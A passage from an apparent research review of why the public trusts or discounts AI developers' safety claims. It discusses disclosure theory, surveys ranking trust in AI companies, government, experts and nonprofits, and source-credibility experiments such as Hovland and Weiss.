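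Disclosure can do harm even when the result is good. The details of a biological test might help an attacker, for example, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a different risk, using a model of a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger. Publishing lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose most when that happens, so they withhold warnings more often. Outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether a laboratory found no danger or found one and kept quiet to protect its lead.

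Companies may not know which results their audience would consider good. A high score on a hacking test could please customers and alarm regulators. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence is safest for a speaker who is unsure what the audience prefers. They also cite research finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, so silence isn't always a sign of poor quality.

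Finally, listeners have to be suspicious enough of what a speaker leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, much as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they had repeated feedback. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback about what a card left out. They may not even know that something was omitted. *Silent Revision* (2026), for example, examines unannounced changes that AI developers made to their safety frameworks. Some of those omissions may be innocent, since the staff who write a list of changes record the ones they had in mind.

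### The practical arguments

One practical reason to favour judging the evidence, even when it is incomplete, is that interested parties do much of the research. *Doctors versus Big Pharma*, in which Ilana Yurkiewicz ultimately sides with the sceptical doctors, cites an estimate that industry paid for nearly 60% of the more than $100 billion spent on research in 2007. The imbalance is even greater in AI, because the companies train the strongest models and keep the records. This is a good argument against ignoring companies, but people can discount a company's claims without ignoring them. A company can also share much of what it knows by giving outsiders access to its data and models, without asking them to accept its conclusions.

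Another argument is that a listener who ignores everything a company says will miss its true warnings as well as its true assurances. The listener will also learn nothing when the company withholds an assurance, which can be strong evidence of danger. But a careful listener would avoid this by discounting mainly the statements that serve the company's interest.

A developer that nobody believes also has little reason to be candid. Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom set it aside as unnatural, because a buyer would hardly ignore precise facts that he could verify. It is more plausible for a risk rating that nobody outside the company can check. Believing the company regardless would give it no more reason to be candid. Listeners encourage candour by giving more credit to claims they can check.

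The hardest problem for this view is that most people cannot assess the evidence even when they have it. Grossman gave the example of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take about four years of medical school to explain to a patient. The doctor could instead call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't verify that. Most readers of a 200-page system card are in the patient's position. They have to rely on someone who can judge the evidence, and they have to choose that person by expertise and trustworthiness. They also need to know what the expert saw, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

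## The view that people respond to something other than motive

People may doubt a company's safety claim for reasons other than what the company gains from it. They may dislike AI, feel that its builders want a different sort of world, or belong to a party that has turned against the industry. In a survey, any of these reactions can look just like suspicion of a commercial motive. On this view, they account for most of the doubt, and people often mention profit to justify an opinion they already held. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where the speaker's motive stays the same while something else changes, but they have few.

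### Shared values

In the 1990s the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people trust an institution if it seems to share the values they consider important in the matter at hand, and rarely investigate whether it is competent or honest. Researchers call this perceived match in values salient value similarity. A parent who worries about children using chatbots could trust a company that seemed to share the worry, without forming any view of its finances.

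Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) tested the idea in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* by asking University of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values produce trust, and trust makes a technology's benefits look larger and its risks smaller. The model explained the students' answers very well. The link between perceived risks and perceived benefits weakened when the researchers controlled for trust, as expected if trust influences both.

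Defenders of the motive account can reply that values and motives are hard to separate. Someone who thinks a company puts sales before safety has judged both its motive and its values, and may have inferred the values from the motive. The two accounts make different predictions only when a speaker with a lot to gain shares the listener's values, or a speaker with nothing to gain does not. For example, a person who wants AI to advance quickly might believe a company's assurance and dismiss a nonprofit's warning. The Zürich survey did not isolate such cases.

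Familiarity can matter too. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a postal survey about the risks of mobile phones. Respondents placed high trust in friends and family, even though they thought they knew more about those risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspected that respondents had answered an easier question, whether they trusted their friends in general. People asked whether they trust a company on AI safety might likewise answer from a general feeling about the company.

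### Accepting the technology first

People may also come to trust or distrust whoever speaks for a technology because they already like or dislike the technology itself. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, contrasts two accounts. In the causal chain account, people who trust an organisation see smaller risks and larger benefits in its technology, and therefore accept it. In the associationist view, people first have a general attitude to the technology, and their more specific judgements follow from it.

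Terwel cites Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon's 2005 study of genetically modified food for the associationist view. Like most research on the question, it relied on correlational data, which can show that trust and acceptance go together but not which came first. Siegrist (2021) concluded in *Trust and Risk Perception* that most studies in the field were still surveys that provided limited information about causality.

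Eiser and White describe an experiment that provides some better evidence. They wrote six pieces of good news and six of bad, and told participants that the events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news about nuclear power lowered trust more than good news raised it, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. Both industries have a commercial interest in public confidence, so that interest alone cannot explain the difference. Eiser and White found something similar with food additives. Bad news outweighed good news for colourings, but only among people who already disliked them, while good news tended to have the larger effect for vitamins.

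This separates prior attitude from motive fairly well, but not perfectly, because participants may have thought one industry was more willing than the other to hide its failures. The pattern may also be rational, since someone with good reason to think nuclear plants are badly run should be slower to believe a report that one is well run.

Terwel's own experiments contradict the strongest claim of reverse causation, that trust is only a by-product of acceptance. He asked Leiden students to read about an unnamed "Organization A" that either supported or opposed carbon capture and storage (collecting carbon dioxide and burying it underground). Because he assigned the descriptions at random, the students' earlier attitudes could not have produced the differences between groups.

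In the first experiment, 73 students read that the organisation knew either a lot or little about carbon dioxide. Those told it knew a lot rated their acceptance of the technology at 4.71 out of 7 if it was in favour and 3.28 if it was against. For those told it knew little, its position made no reliable difference. The descriptions did not mention motive, so competence can evidently affect acceptance by itself.

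In the second experiment, 75 students read that the organisation was either honest or dishonest. When it was described as honest, its position had no reliable effect, although acceptance of the technology was somewhat higher when the organisation supported it. When it was described as dishonest, acceptance was 3.59 if the organisation supported the technology and 4.72 if it opposed it. Discounting cannot easily explain this result, because listeners who give a speaker's opinion no weight should accept the technology equally whichever side the speaker takes. These students moved away from the organisation's position. Terwel suggested that they had reacted emotionally and then adjusted their view of the benefits to match, which resembles the associationist view. He concluded that both accounts might be right, for different kinds of trust.

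Defenders of the motive account can cite this second result as partial support, since the students read that the dishonest organisation's information had varied with its interests. But the students also read that it had often misled people and that a journalists' board had ranked it among the least reliable organisations, and this bad record alone could explain the result.

Expected benefits also seem to matter a great deal. In the first experiment, competence changed acceptance through expected benefits but not through perceived risks. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* found no evidence that trust affected acceptance directly. It linked trust to acceptance through perceived benefits and, less strongly, perceived risks. Its model assumed that trust came first and did not test the reverse order. If benefits play a similar role for AI, people who find an AI model useful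 may accept a reassuring system card partly because they want to keep using the model.

### What people hold against AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) measured separate components of trust, which allows a rough test. In national surveys run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, US adults rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general on all 13 statements they were given about both groups. The table shows the gaps for February 2025, when 1,716 people answered, in points on a five-point scale. The shares are calculated from the sum of the 13 gaps, with each statement weighted equally.

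| Subject of the statements | Gap on each statement | Share of total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the country; benefit to the respondent | 0.50; 0.54 | 24% |
| Bias in their work; overcoming bias | 0.45; 0.42 | 20% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.59 | 14% |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 0.52 | 12% |
| Unintended consequences | 0.52 | 12% |
| Competence | 0.26 | 6% |
| Catching mistakes; taking responsibility; preventing fraud | 0.15; 0.11; 0.06 | 7% |
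| Cutting corners; feeling superior | 0.11; 0.05 | 4% |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a perceived lack of prudence, specifically the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that statement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans surveyed also agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. But people also doubted scientists in general on this point, so it accounts for only about an eighth of the gap. Adding the statements on cutting corners and feeling superior raises the share to only 16%. Perceived bias accounts for a fifth, so prudence and bias together explain just over a third of the gap.

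A defender of the motive account could argue that suspicion of financial motives also lowers ratings for trustworthiness. Adding the trustworthiness statement to the two on bias raises the share to 34%, and adding the one on shared values raises it to 46%. Counting all these statements toward motive is generous, because people can also suspect political bias or distrust someone they consider reckless. A stronger argument is that the survey asked about AI scientists rather than AI companies, whose commercial interest is more obvious.

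In the same data, the best predictor of support for federal funding of AI research in 2025 was perceived benefit, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31. Credibility and prudence had smaller coefficients, and perceived lack of bias had no detectable relationship with support after adjustment for the other factors. But people can want the government to pay for AI research without believing what the researchers say about its safety.

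### News about AI

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Milena Nikolova and Marco Angrisani (2025) tested whether the subject of AI lowers trust. They randomly assigned 1,491 US adults to two groups, which read short news excerpts about advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships. One group read about AI, including ChatGPT's language abilities, a system that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots such as Replika that act as romantic partners. The other group read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI, such as research on how babies learn language.

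People trusted the AI advances less in every field, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in relationships. According to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, the researchers' own summary, fear, excitement, perceived benefit to society, and how well people felt they understood the advance together explained 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in linguistics. The most important factor was fear in linguistics, a lack of excitement in medicine, and a lack of perceived benefit in relationships.

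A large part of the distrust was associated with feelings about AI and expectations of what it would do. But the experiment can't show that motive is unimportant, because it didn't vary who was speaking and the four factors don't include motive. The AI excerpts on linguistics and relationships also concerned commercial products, while the research on babies' speech involved no obvious product, and some readers may have reacted to that difference. The percentages are further uncertain because the researchers assigned the news at random but not the feelings, so a reader's distrust of an advance might have caused their fear of it.

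### Trust in AI companies and support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. It measured trust in AI companies by averaging three questions about whether respondents trusted companies in general, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. The second question is about motive and the third is about competence, so the average can't separate them.

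The first regressions that included trust did not include perceived risk. In these, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in trust in companies was associated with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for slowing AI development and 0.11 in support for banning advanced AI. When perceived risk was added, the fall in support for a slowdown shrank to 0.14, and the fall in support for a ban was no longer distinguishable from zero. Perceived risk strongly predicted support, with coefficients of 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

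Perhaps people who trust the companies conclude that AI is less risky and so see less need for regulation. That would fit the motive account, because distrust of profit-seeking companies would then be an early cause of the fear of AI. Or people may first decide how dangerous AI is and then trust or distrust its makers accordingly. A survey taken at one time is equally consistent with both explanations. But the data are public, so researchers could at least rerun the analysis using only the question about profits.

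Another result fits poorly with the motive account. Trust in AI companies correlated at 0.68 with trust in governments and at 0.67 with trust in AI systems themselves, where 1 would be a perfect match. Governments and companies have different things to gain, and AI systems have no financial stake, so people who were thinking mainly about motives should have distinguished them more sharply. Some of the overlap may be due to the survey's design, since one question asked people to rate their trust in companies, governments and other "parts" of AI systems together.

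### Nationality and party

People may also trust a speaker because it belongs to their own group. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They rated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and OpenAI's ChatGPT on cognitive trust, which concerned reliability and competence, and affective trust, which concerned emotional comfort, including willingness to share their feelings with the chatbot.

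DeepSeek led by only 0.08 points on the five-point cognitive trust scale, but by 0.26 on the affective one. Its affective lead was 0.43 among people with high trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI and 0.09 among those with low trust. Both developers want users, so commercial interest does not explain the preference very well, and the small cognitive gap suggests that perceived competence doesn't either.

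The study can't isolate nationality, though. DeepSeek may suit Chinese speakers better, and people in mainland China often need special software to reach ChatGPT. Participants were also judging products they used, and a person can enjoy confiding in a chatbot without believing its maker's safety report. Defenders of the motive account could also argue that nationality affects trust partly by changing which motives people suspect, since a foreign company may seem to have political motives that a domestic one lacks.

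Changes in American opinion point more directly to group identity. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. (Both groups include people who lean towards the party.) Between the surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew does not say what caused the shift, but it is what one would expect if people trusted a government more when their own party ran it.

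Democrats and Republicans also diverged in their views of companies. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%. The figure for all adults was 59% in both years, so the total does not show this change. The companies wanted to sell AI throughout, so their commercial interest alone does not easily explain the new partisan gap.

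Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree more about what the government should do about AI than about AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected its effect on the country to be negative. The gap between non-users and heavy users was much larger, with 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expecting a negative effect. This could be because using AI makes people less worried or because worried people avoid it.

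Group loyalty can raise trust as well as lower it. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that conservatives have lost trust in science while liberals have gained it, and that neither group's trust matches how trustworthy science is. By that argument, Republicans' growing confidence in AI companies needs explaining as much as Democrats' growing doubt does.

The Pew figures are still compatible with the motive account. Democrats may believe that the new administration wants to please AI companies and that the companies want favours from it. They would then be judging motives, with their party affecting which motives they noticed. Pew asked how much confidence people had but not why, so its figures cannot distinguish this explanation from simple dislike of the other side. Respondents may also have been judging competence, since the question was whether the government could regulate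 AI effectively.

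## How far people trust companies, governments, universities and nonprofits on AI

Where AI companies rank in surveys of trust depends heavily on the question. Americans rank them below the federal government in some surveys and above it in others taken only a few months apart. This suggests that people don't doubt AI companies mainly because of what the companies gain, since the companies should then come last whatever the question. Independent experts and university researchers usually rank above both companies and the government, though several surveys leave them out.

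### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic (2026) published the largest of these surveys. The polling firm YouGov conducted it in November and December 2025, asking 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Of these respondents, 43% trusted independent experts, 20% trusted the federal government, and 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The percentages for all the institutions add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. The total includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know", which makes every percentage somewhat lower.

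Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) comes closer to measuring perceived motive. The polling firm asked 1,690 US adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% thought the companies had designed the proposals mainly to benefit themselves, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% for both reasons equally. The other third were unsure. The wording of the answers may have biased the result. The self-interest option included an explanation of how the proposals would benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition, while the public-protection option included only a genuine wish to prevent harm.

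Verasight also asked about a model whose safety Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that month. Asked whom they would trust more to determine whether the model was safe if they had to pick, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, which is unsurprising since only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude.

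Other pollsters asked about different tasks. Fathom, a US organisation that works on AI governance, asked who would make sure that AI had proper guardrails (*Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, 2025). In a report published by the polling firm Morning Consult, Laughlin compared how far people trusted various institutions to use AI responsibly (*The AI Trust Report*, 2026). Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, at the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, asked who should run the most capable systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

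*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. The firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about the leaders of AI companies. Quotation marks in the table enclose the pollsters' own words.

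| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025; 51,993 Americans aged 16+ | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Anthropic | Independent experts 43%; federal government 20%; international bodies 20%; state and local government 19%; AI companies 15% |
| Verasight, on proposed rules | June 2026; 1,690 US adults | "which of the following best reflects your view?" | Verasight | Mainly benefit companies 43%; mainly protect public 9%; both equally 15%; unsure 33% |
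| Verasight, on one model | Same survey | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Verasight | US government 30%; Anthropic 14%; not familiar enough 56% |
| Bryson Gillette | Sept–Oct 2025; 2,000 US adults | Most trusted "for guidance on AI safety" | Future of Life Institute | University AI researchers lead, with international bodies and nonprofit AI researchers also high; one in five trust nobody |
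| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published Sept 2026; US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University | A lot or some 24%; not so much or none 74% |
| Laughlin | May 2026; 1,048 US adults | Whether each "can be trusted to use AI responsibly" | Morning Consult | Yes minus no: schools and universities −3; AI companies −14; federal government −28 |
| Fathom | Aug–Sept 2025; 2,036 Americans | Trust "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" | Fathom | Independent experts 56%; nonprofits 51%; technology companies 50%; federal agencies 42% |
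| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025; 2,000 US adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | RAND researchers | "None of the above" first; partnerships lead the other answers |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Published 2025; over 48,000 people, 47 countries | Confidence "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" | KPMG and University of Melbourne | Moderate or high, advanced and emerging economies: big technology companies 64% and 84%; government 58% and 65%; universities and healthcare bodies 78% to 88% |

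### How far experts, universities and nonprofits lead

People trusted independent experts most in Anthropic's and Fathom's surveys, and university AI researchers most in the Future of Life Institute's. This agreement makes the results somewhat more credible, because Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, which wants to halt much of Anthropic's work, would like the public to believe different things.

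However, the labels may explain part of the experts' lead. The phrase "independent experts" implies that these people are competent and have no stake in the answer. Fathom's label added that some of them came from groups representing the public interest, which put companies at a further disadvantage. It is also unclear from the answers whether people were responding to the expertise or the independence.

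University researchers provide a better test, since they are not labelled independent. People in the 47-country study also had more confidence in universities and healthcare organisations than in government or business. In Laughlin's survey, more people distrusted "schools and universities" to use AI responsibly than trusted them, though the gap was smaller than for AI companies. Some respondents may have been thinking of classrooms rather than research.

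The experts' lead ranged from 28 points over AI companies in Anthropic's survey to six over technology companies in Fathom's, where it was one point among Republicans. Fathom nevertheless says in its summary that Americans trust independent experts "far more" than government or industry. To compare experts with the federal government, Fathom uses the 35% of respondents who trusted elected officials in Washington, but 42% trusted federal agencies, which would do most of the regulating.

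The motive account doesn't easily explain how people see nonprofits. Nonprofits have no shareholders, yet Fathom found that trust in them was only one point higher than trust in the technology companies that develop AI, well within the margin of error. Fewer people distrusted nonprofits (36%, compared with 42% for the companies), and more were unsure about them. Being a nonprofit may therefore make active distrust less likely without making people much more confident.

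People who know more about AI also seem to distinguish more between sources. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers, and AI companies' executives and engineers equally for guidance on safety. Those with the highest scores trusted university researchers most, but a quarter of them trusted nobody.

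The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% of adults named AI researchers at universities, AI researchers at nonprofits or international bodies among their most trusted sources on safety. Because this figure combines all three groups, it isn't directly comparable with another survey's figure for a single institution.

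### Why companies and government change places

Technology companies led federal agencies in trust by eight points in Fathom's survey, but the federal government led AI companies by five points in Anthropic's survey a few months later. Opinion probably did not change that fast, since Fathom had found almost no movement in trust in either between 2024 and 2025. Party loyalty does not explain Fathom's result, because companies were ahead among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The surveys more likely differed because they asked about trusting these institutions to do different things.

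People tend to trust companies more than government when the question is about developing or using AI, a pattern reported both by Laughlin and by Gillespie and colleagues. People who build AI can be expected to know how it works, but the public doubts that officials do. In Fathom's focus groups, a California Democrat said legislators "aren't AI experts", and an Ohio independent called the federal government very slow.

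People tend to favour government more when asked who should have authority over AI or judge whether it is safe. Anthropic asked about making decisions, and Verasight asked about judging a model built by one of the two institutions being compared. Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Respondents favoured the government by 49% to 15%, although the answer favouring companies included the argument that they understand the technology better than regulators. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, national regulatory agencies were among the top three choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth.

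A good explanation for this pattern, from the motive account, is that people see companies as expert but don't trust them where a conflict of interest would do the most damage.

The pattern could also come from a belief about who has the right to decide. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Many people evidently want the government involved without trusting it to do the job well. They might give it the final say over a model because voters can remove a government, even if they don't think its judgement is more honest than a company's.

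Fathom's own question was about ensuring that AI has proper guardrails. That sounds like governing, and Fathom interpreted it that way, yet respondents trusted companies more than government to do it. They may have pictured a guardrail as something a company builds into its product. In a later Fathom survey, *AI Governance*, people preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%, which suggests that trusting companies with guardrails doesn't mean wanting them to decide alone.

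Some surveys ask about a different task for each institution. Pew's February 2026 survey asked about the government regulating AI and about companies developing and using it. People in both parties doubted the companies less than the government, but someone could hold that view and still want the government to overrule the companies.

The answer scale affects the measured level of trust more than the ranking of institutions. Fathom's 50% for technology companies combines 20% who trusted them "a lot" with 30% who trusted them "some". The 20% is much closer to the companies' 15% in Anthropic's survey, but still higher than the 14% who trusted federal agencies "a lot".

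Quinnipiac used a similar scale and found that only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in AI company leaders. It asked about executives rather than firms, and a year later, after warnings about rogue AI agents, so either difference could explain the lower figure. Laughlin's results somewhat support the explanation that people trust executives less than firms, since only 12% of adults agreed that AI company leaders were generally credible and trustworthy.

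Changing one adverb in a survey question might change how much trust people report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares two international surveys from spring 2025. The polling firm Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively". The surveys also used different samples and methods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

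Sargent and colleagues let respondents choose only one answer, and "none of the above" was the most popular. They treated it as "no opinion", which seems reasonable for a question about unfamiliar arrangements, but people who distrusted every institution on the list could equally have chosen it. The list included neither universities nor nonprofits. More than half of those who chose a form of oversight preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Respondents who cared most about monitoring AI were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

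### Where the motive is the same and trust differs

Some of these surveys allow a rough test of whether a commercial motive by itself lowers trust. Verasight asked whether various industries did more good or more harm. The table shows the share who answered "more good" minus the share who answered "more harm."

| Industry | More good | More harm | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 20% | +18 |
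| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 31% | +4 |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | −10 |
| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 40% | −15 |
| Social media companies | 16% | 51% | −35 |
| Tobacco companies | 7% | 75% | −68 |

All these industries sell things for profit, so the profit motive cannot explain the differences between them. People may think some industries have been more willing than others to put profit before safety, which would make their records the cause. However, the question was about harm, and a person can think cigarettes are deadly without having a view on whether tobacco companies tell the truth.

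Leading AI brands also score higher on trust than AI companies in general. According to Laughlin, ten leading brands averaged net trust of +8.5 in April 2026, when Morning Consult asked whether people trusted each one to do the right thing. In early May, "AI companies" as a group scored −14 on using AI responsibly. The different wording may explain some of the gap, but familiarity with the brands could too. Google's Gemini gained six points over the year, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost more than five. Around three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic or xAI.

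Trust differs even more between countries. Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT of +80 in Nigeria, +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. Gillespie and colleagues found that over 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. Stanford HAI cautions that online samples in emerging economies can over-represent younger, urban and educated people, as happened in Nigeria, but notes that the country differences remained after adjustment for age and education.

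Trust in governments varies just as widely. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, so a single ranking of trust in companies and governments cannot hold in every country. Most of the surveys that compare several institutions cover only the United States.

People also differ in how readily they trust institutions in general. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily for both work and personal life trusted every institution in Anthropic's survey, commercial or not, more than the public did. In the 47-country study, confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI correlated at 0.54 with trust in AI systems. Both findings are consistent with the associationist view of trust.

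### Surveys before ChatGPT

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that 50% trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), which published the survey, found that respondents trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations to manage AI more than they trusted the government.

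This result counts against the wording explanation, because "managing" AI sounds more like governing it than building it. The high figure for the military also suggests that "government" is too broad a category. A person might trust the armed forces with AI but not Congress, and a pollster who asks only about "the federal government" would miss the difference.

AI researchers trusted the military less than the public did. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. Facebook and its Western rivals all hoped to profit from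 AI, so even these well-informed respondents were judging companies on more than commercial interest.

### Sponsors, and the difference between trust and belief

Most of the sponsors have some stake in the answers. Readers have little reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating distrust of AI companies, since that finding is awkward for Anthropic too. But Anthropic also uses the report to recommend its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing, and the high trust in independent experts supports that proposal. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, also found that people trust experts most. The 47-country study, in which universities were highly trusted, was run by a university with funding from KPMG, which advises businesses on AI. Morning Consult sells the brand tracking data used in its report, and gains if AI companies worry about their reputations.

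The Future of Life Institute's survey described "superhuman AI" and asked respondents about risks including human extinction. If the question about trusted sources came afterwards, respondents may have had those risks in mind when they answered it. Readers can check the wording of a poll much more easily than the tests behind a system card.

A more serious limit is that respondents in these surveys mostly give each institution a single rating. Someone who discounts a company's assurances but not its admissions against its own interest would need to give at least two. Laughlin's survey comes closest to separating them. In it, 13% of adults agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. Only two of the 32 favourable and unfavourable statements about AI companies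 drew agreement from more than a third of adults, so people who did not agree with a statement may have had no view.

People are also less likely to have a view about a particular model than about institutions in general. In Verasight's survey, 35% were unsure who should have the final say in safety disputes, but 56% had no opinion on the model in dispute. The 30% who trusted the government more on that model may still have accepted Anthropic's evidence that it was safe, because Verasight asked only whose judgement they trusted more.

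## Experiments that change the source and keep the claim the same

A survey showing that people trust universities more than AI companies doesn't show that they would believe a particular statement more if a university made it. Universities and companies make different claims, and someone who distrusts a speaker might have rejected the claim whoever made it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, saw this problem in earlier research on an Army orientation film. Viewers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought it aimed to inform them, but suspicious people might respond less to any film.

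An experimenter can avoid the problem by writing one message and randomly assigning the source each reader sees, much as Terwel did. The groups of readers are otherwise similar, so if one believes the message more, by a margin too large for chance, the source explains the difference.

These experiments show that a source matters, but not necessarily why. A company and a university differ in expertise, familiarity and perceived values as well as in what they stand to gain. To isolate the effect of motive, an experimenter has to change only what the speaker stands to gain, which is hard with real organisations.

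### Trusted and distrusted authors

Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students booklets of four short articles, each ending with the name of its author or publication. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

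The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. When an article came from a trusted source, the share of readers who moved towards its conclusion was 23.0 percentage points higher than the share who moved away. For a distrusted source, the difference was 6.6 points. Students remembered the facts about equally well in both cases, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. They had therefore evidently read the distrusted articles but were less willing to accept the conclusions.

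The effect varied by topic. Oppenheimer shifted opinion by 36 points and *Pravda* by none. On whether antihistamines should still be sold without a prescription, which is close to a safety claim, a medical journal shifted opinion by 23 points and a popular picture magazine by 13. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist shifted opinion slightly more than *Fortune*, although each version had only about 30 readers. Students might also have distrusted sources for different reasons, doubting *Pravda*'s honesty but the columnist's knowledge of business, so the experiment is evidence about credibility in general and not about motive.

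Hovland and Weiss repeated the questionnaire four weeks later. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Sleeper Effect*, readers had by then separated the arguments from their sources, and the source no longer mattered. If AI safety claims work the same way, an assurance that people discount on the day of a model's release could still influence them a month later. The source's influence may fade less for AI companies, though, because people who use a company's products often see its name.

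Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) came closer to isolating motive. Participants read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. His character and knowledge were the same in both cases, and only his interest in the conclusion differed.

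This is good evidence that listeners find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, but they have to recognise that it does. An AI company that calls for stricter regulation of AI is in a somewhat similar position to the criminal who asks for tougher courts. But many Americans in Verasight's survey thought AI companies' proposed rules were self-serving, and they would probably not find the company's call much more credible.

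### Who paid for the drug trial

Some experiments in medicine are closer to the AI case, because a drug trial report, like a system card, often comes from a company with a product to sell. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim (2012) invited 503 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) to judge abstracts about three invented drugs, and 269 responded. Each abstract described a trial of high, medium or low rigour and named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as its funder.

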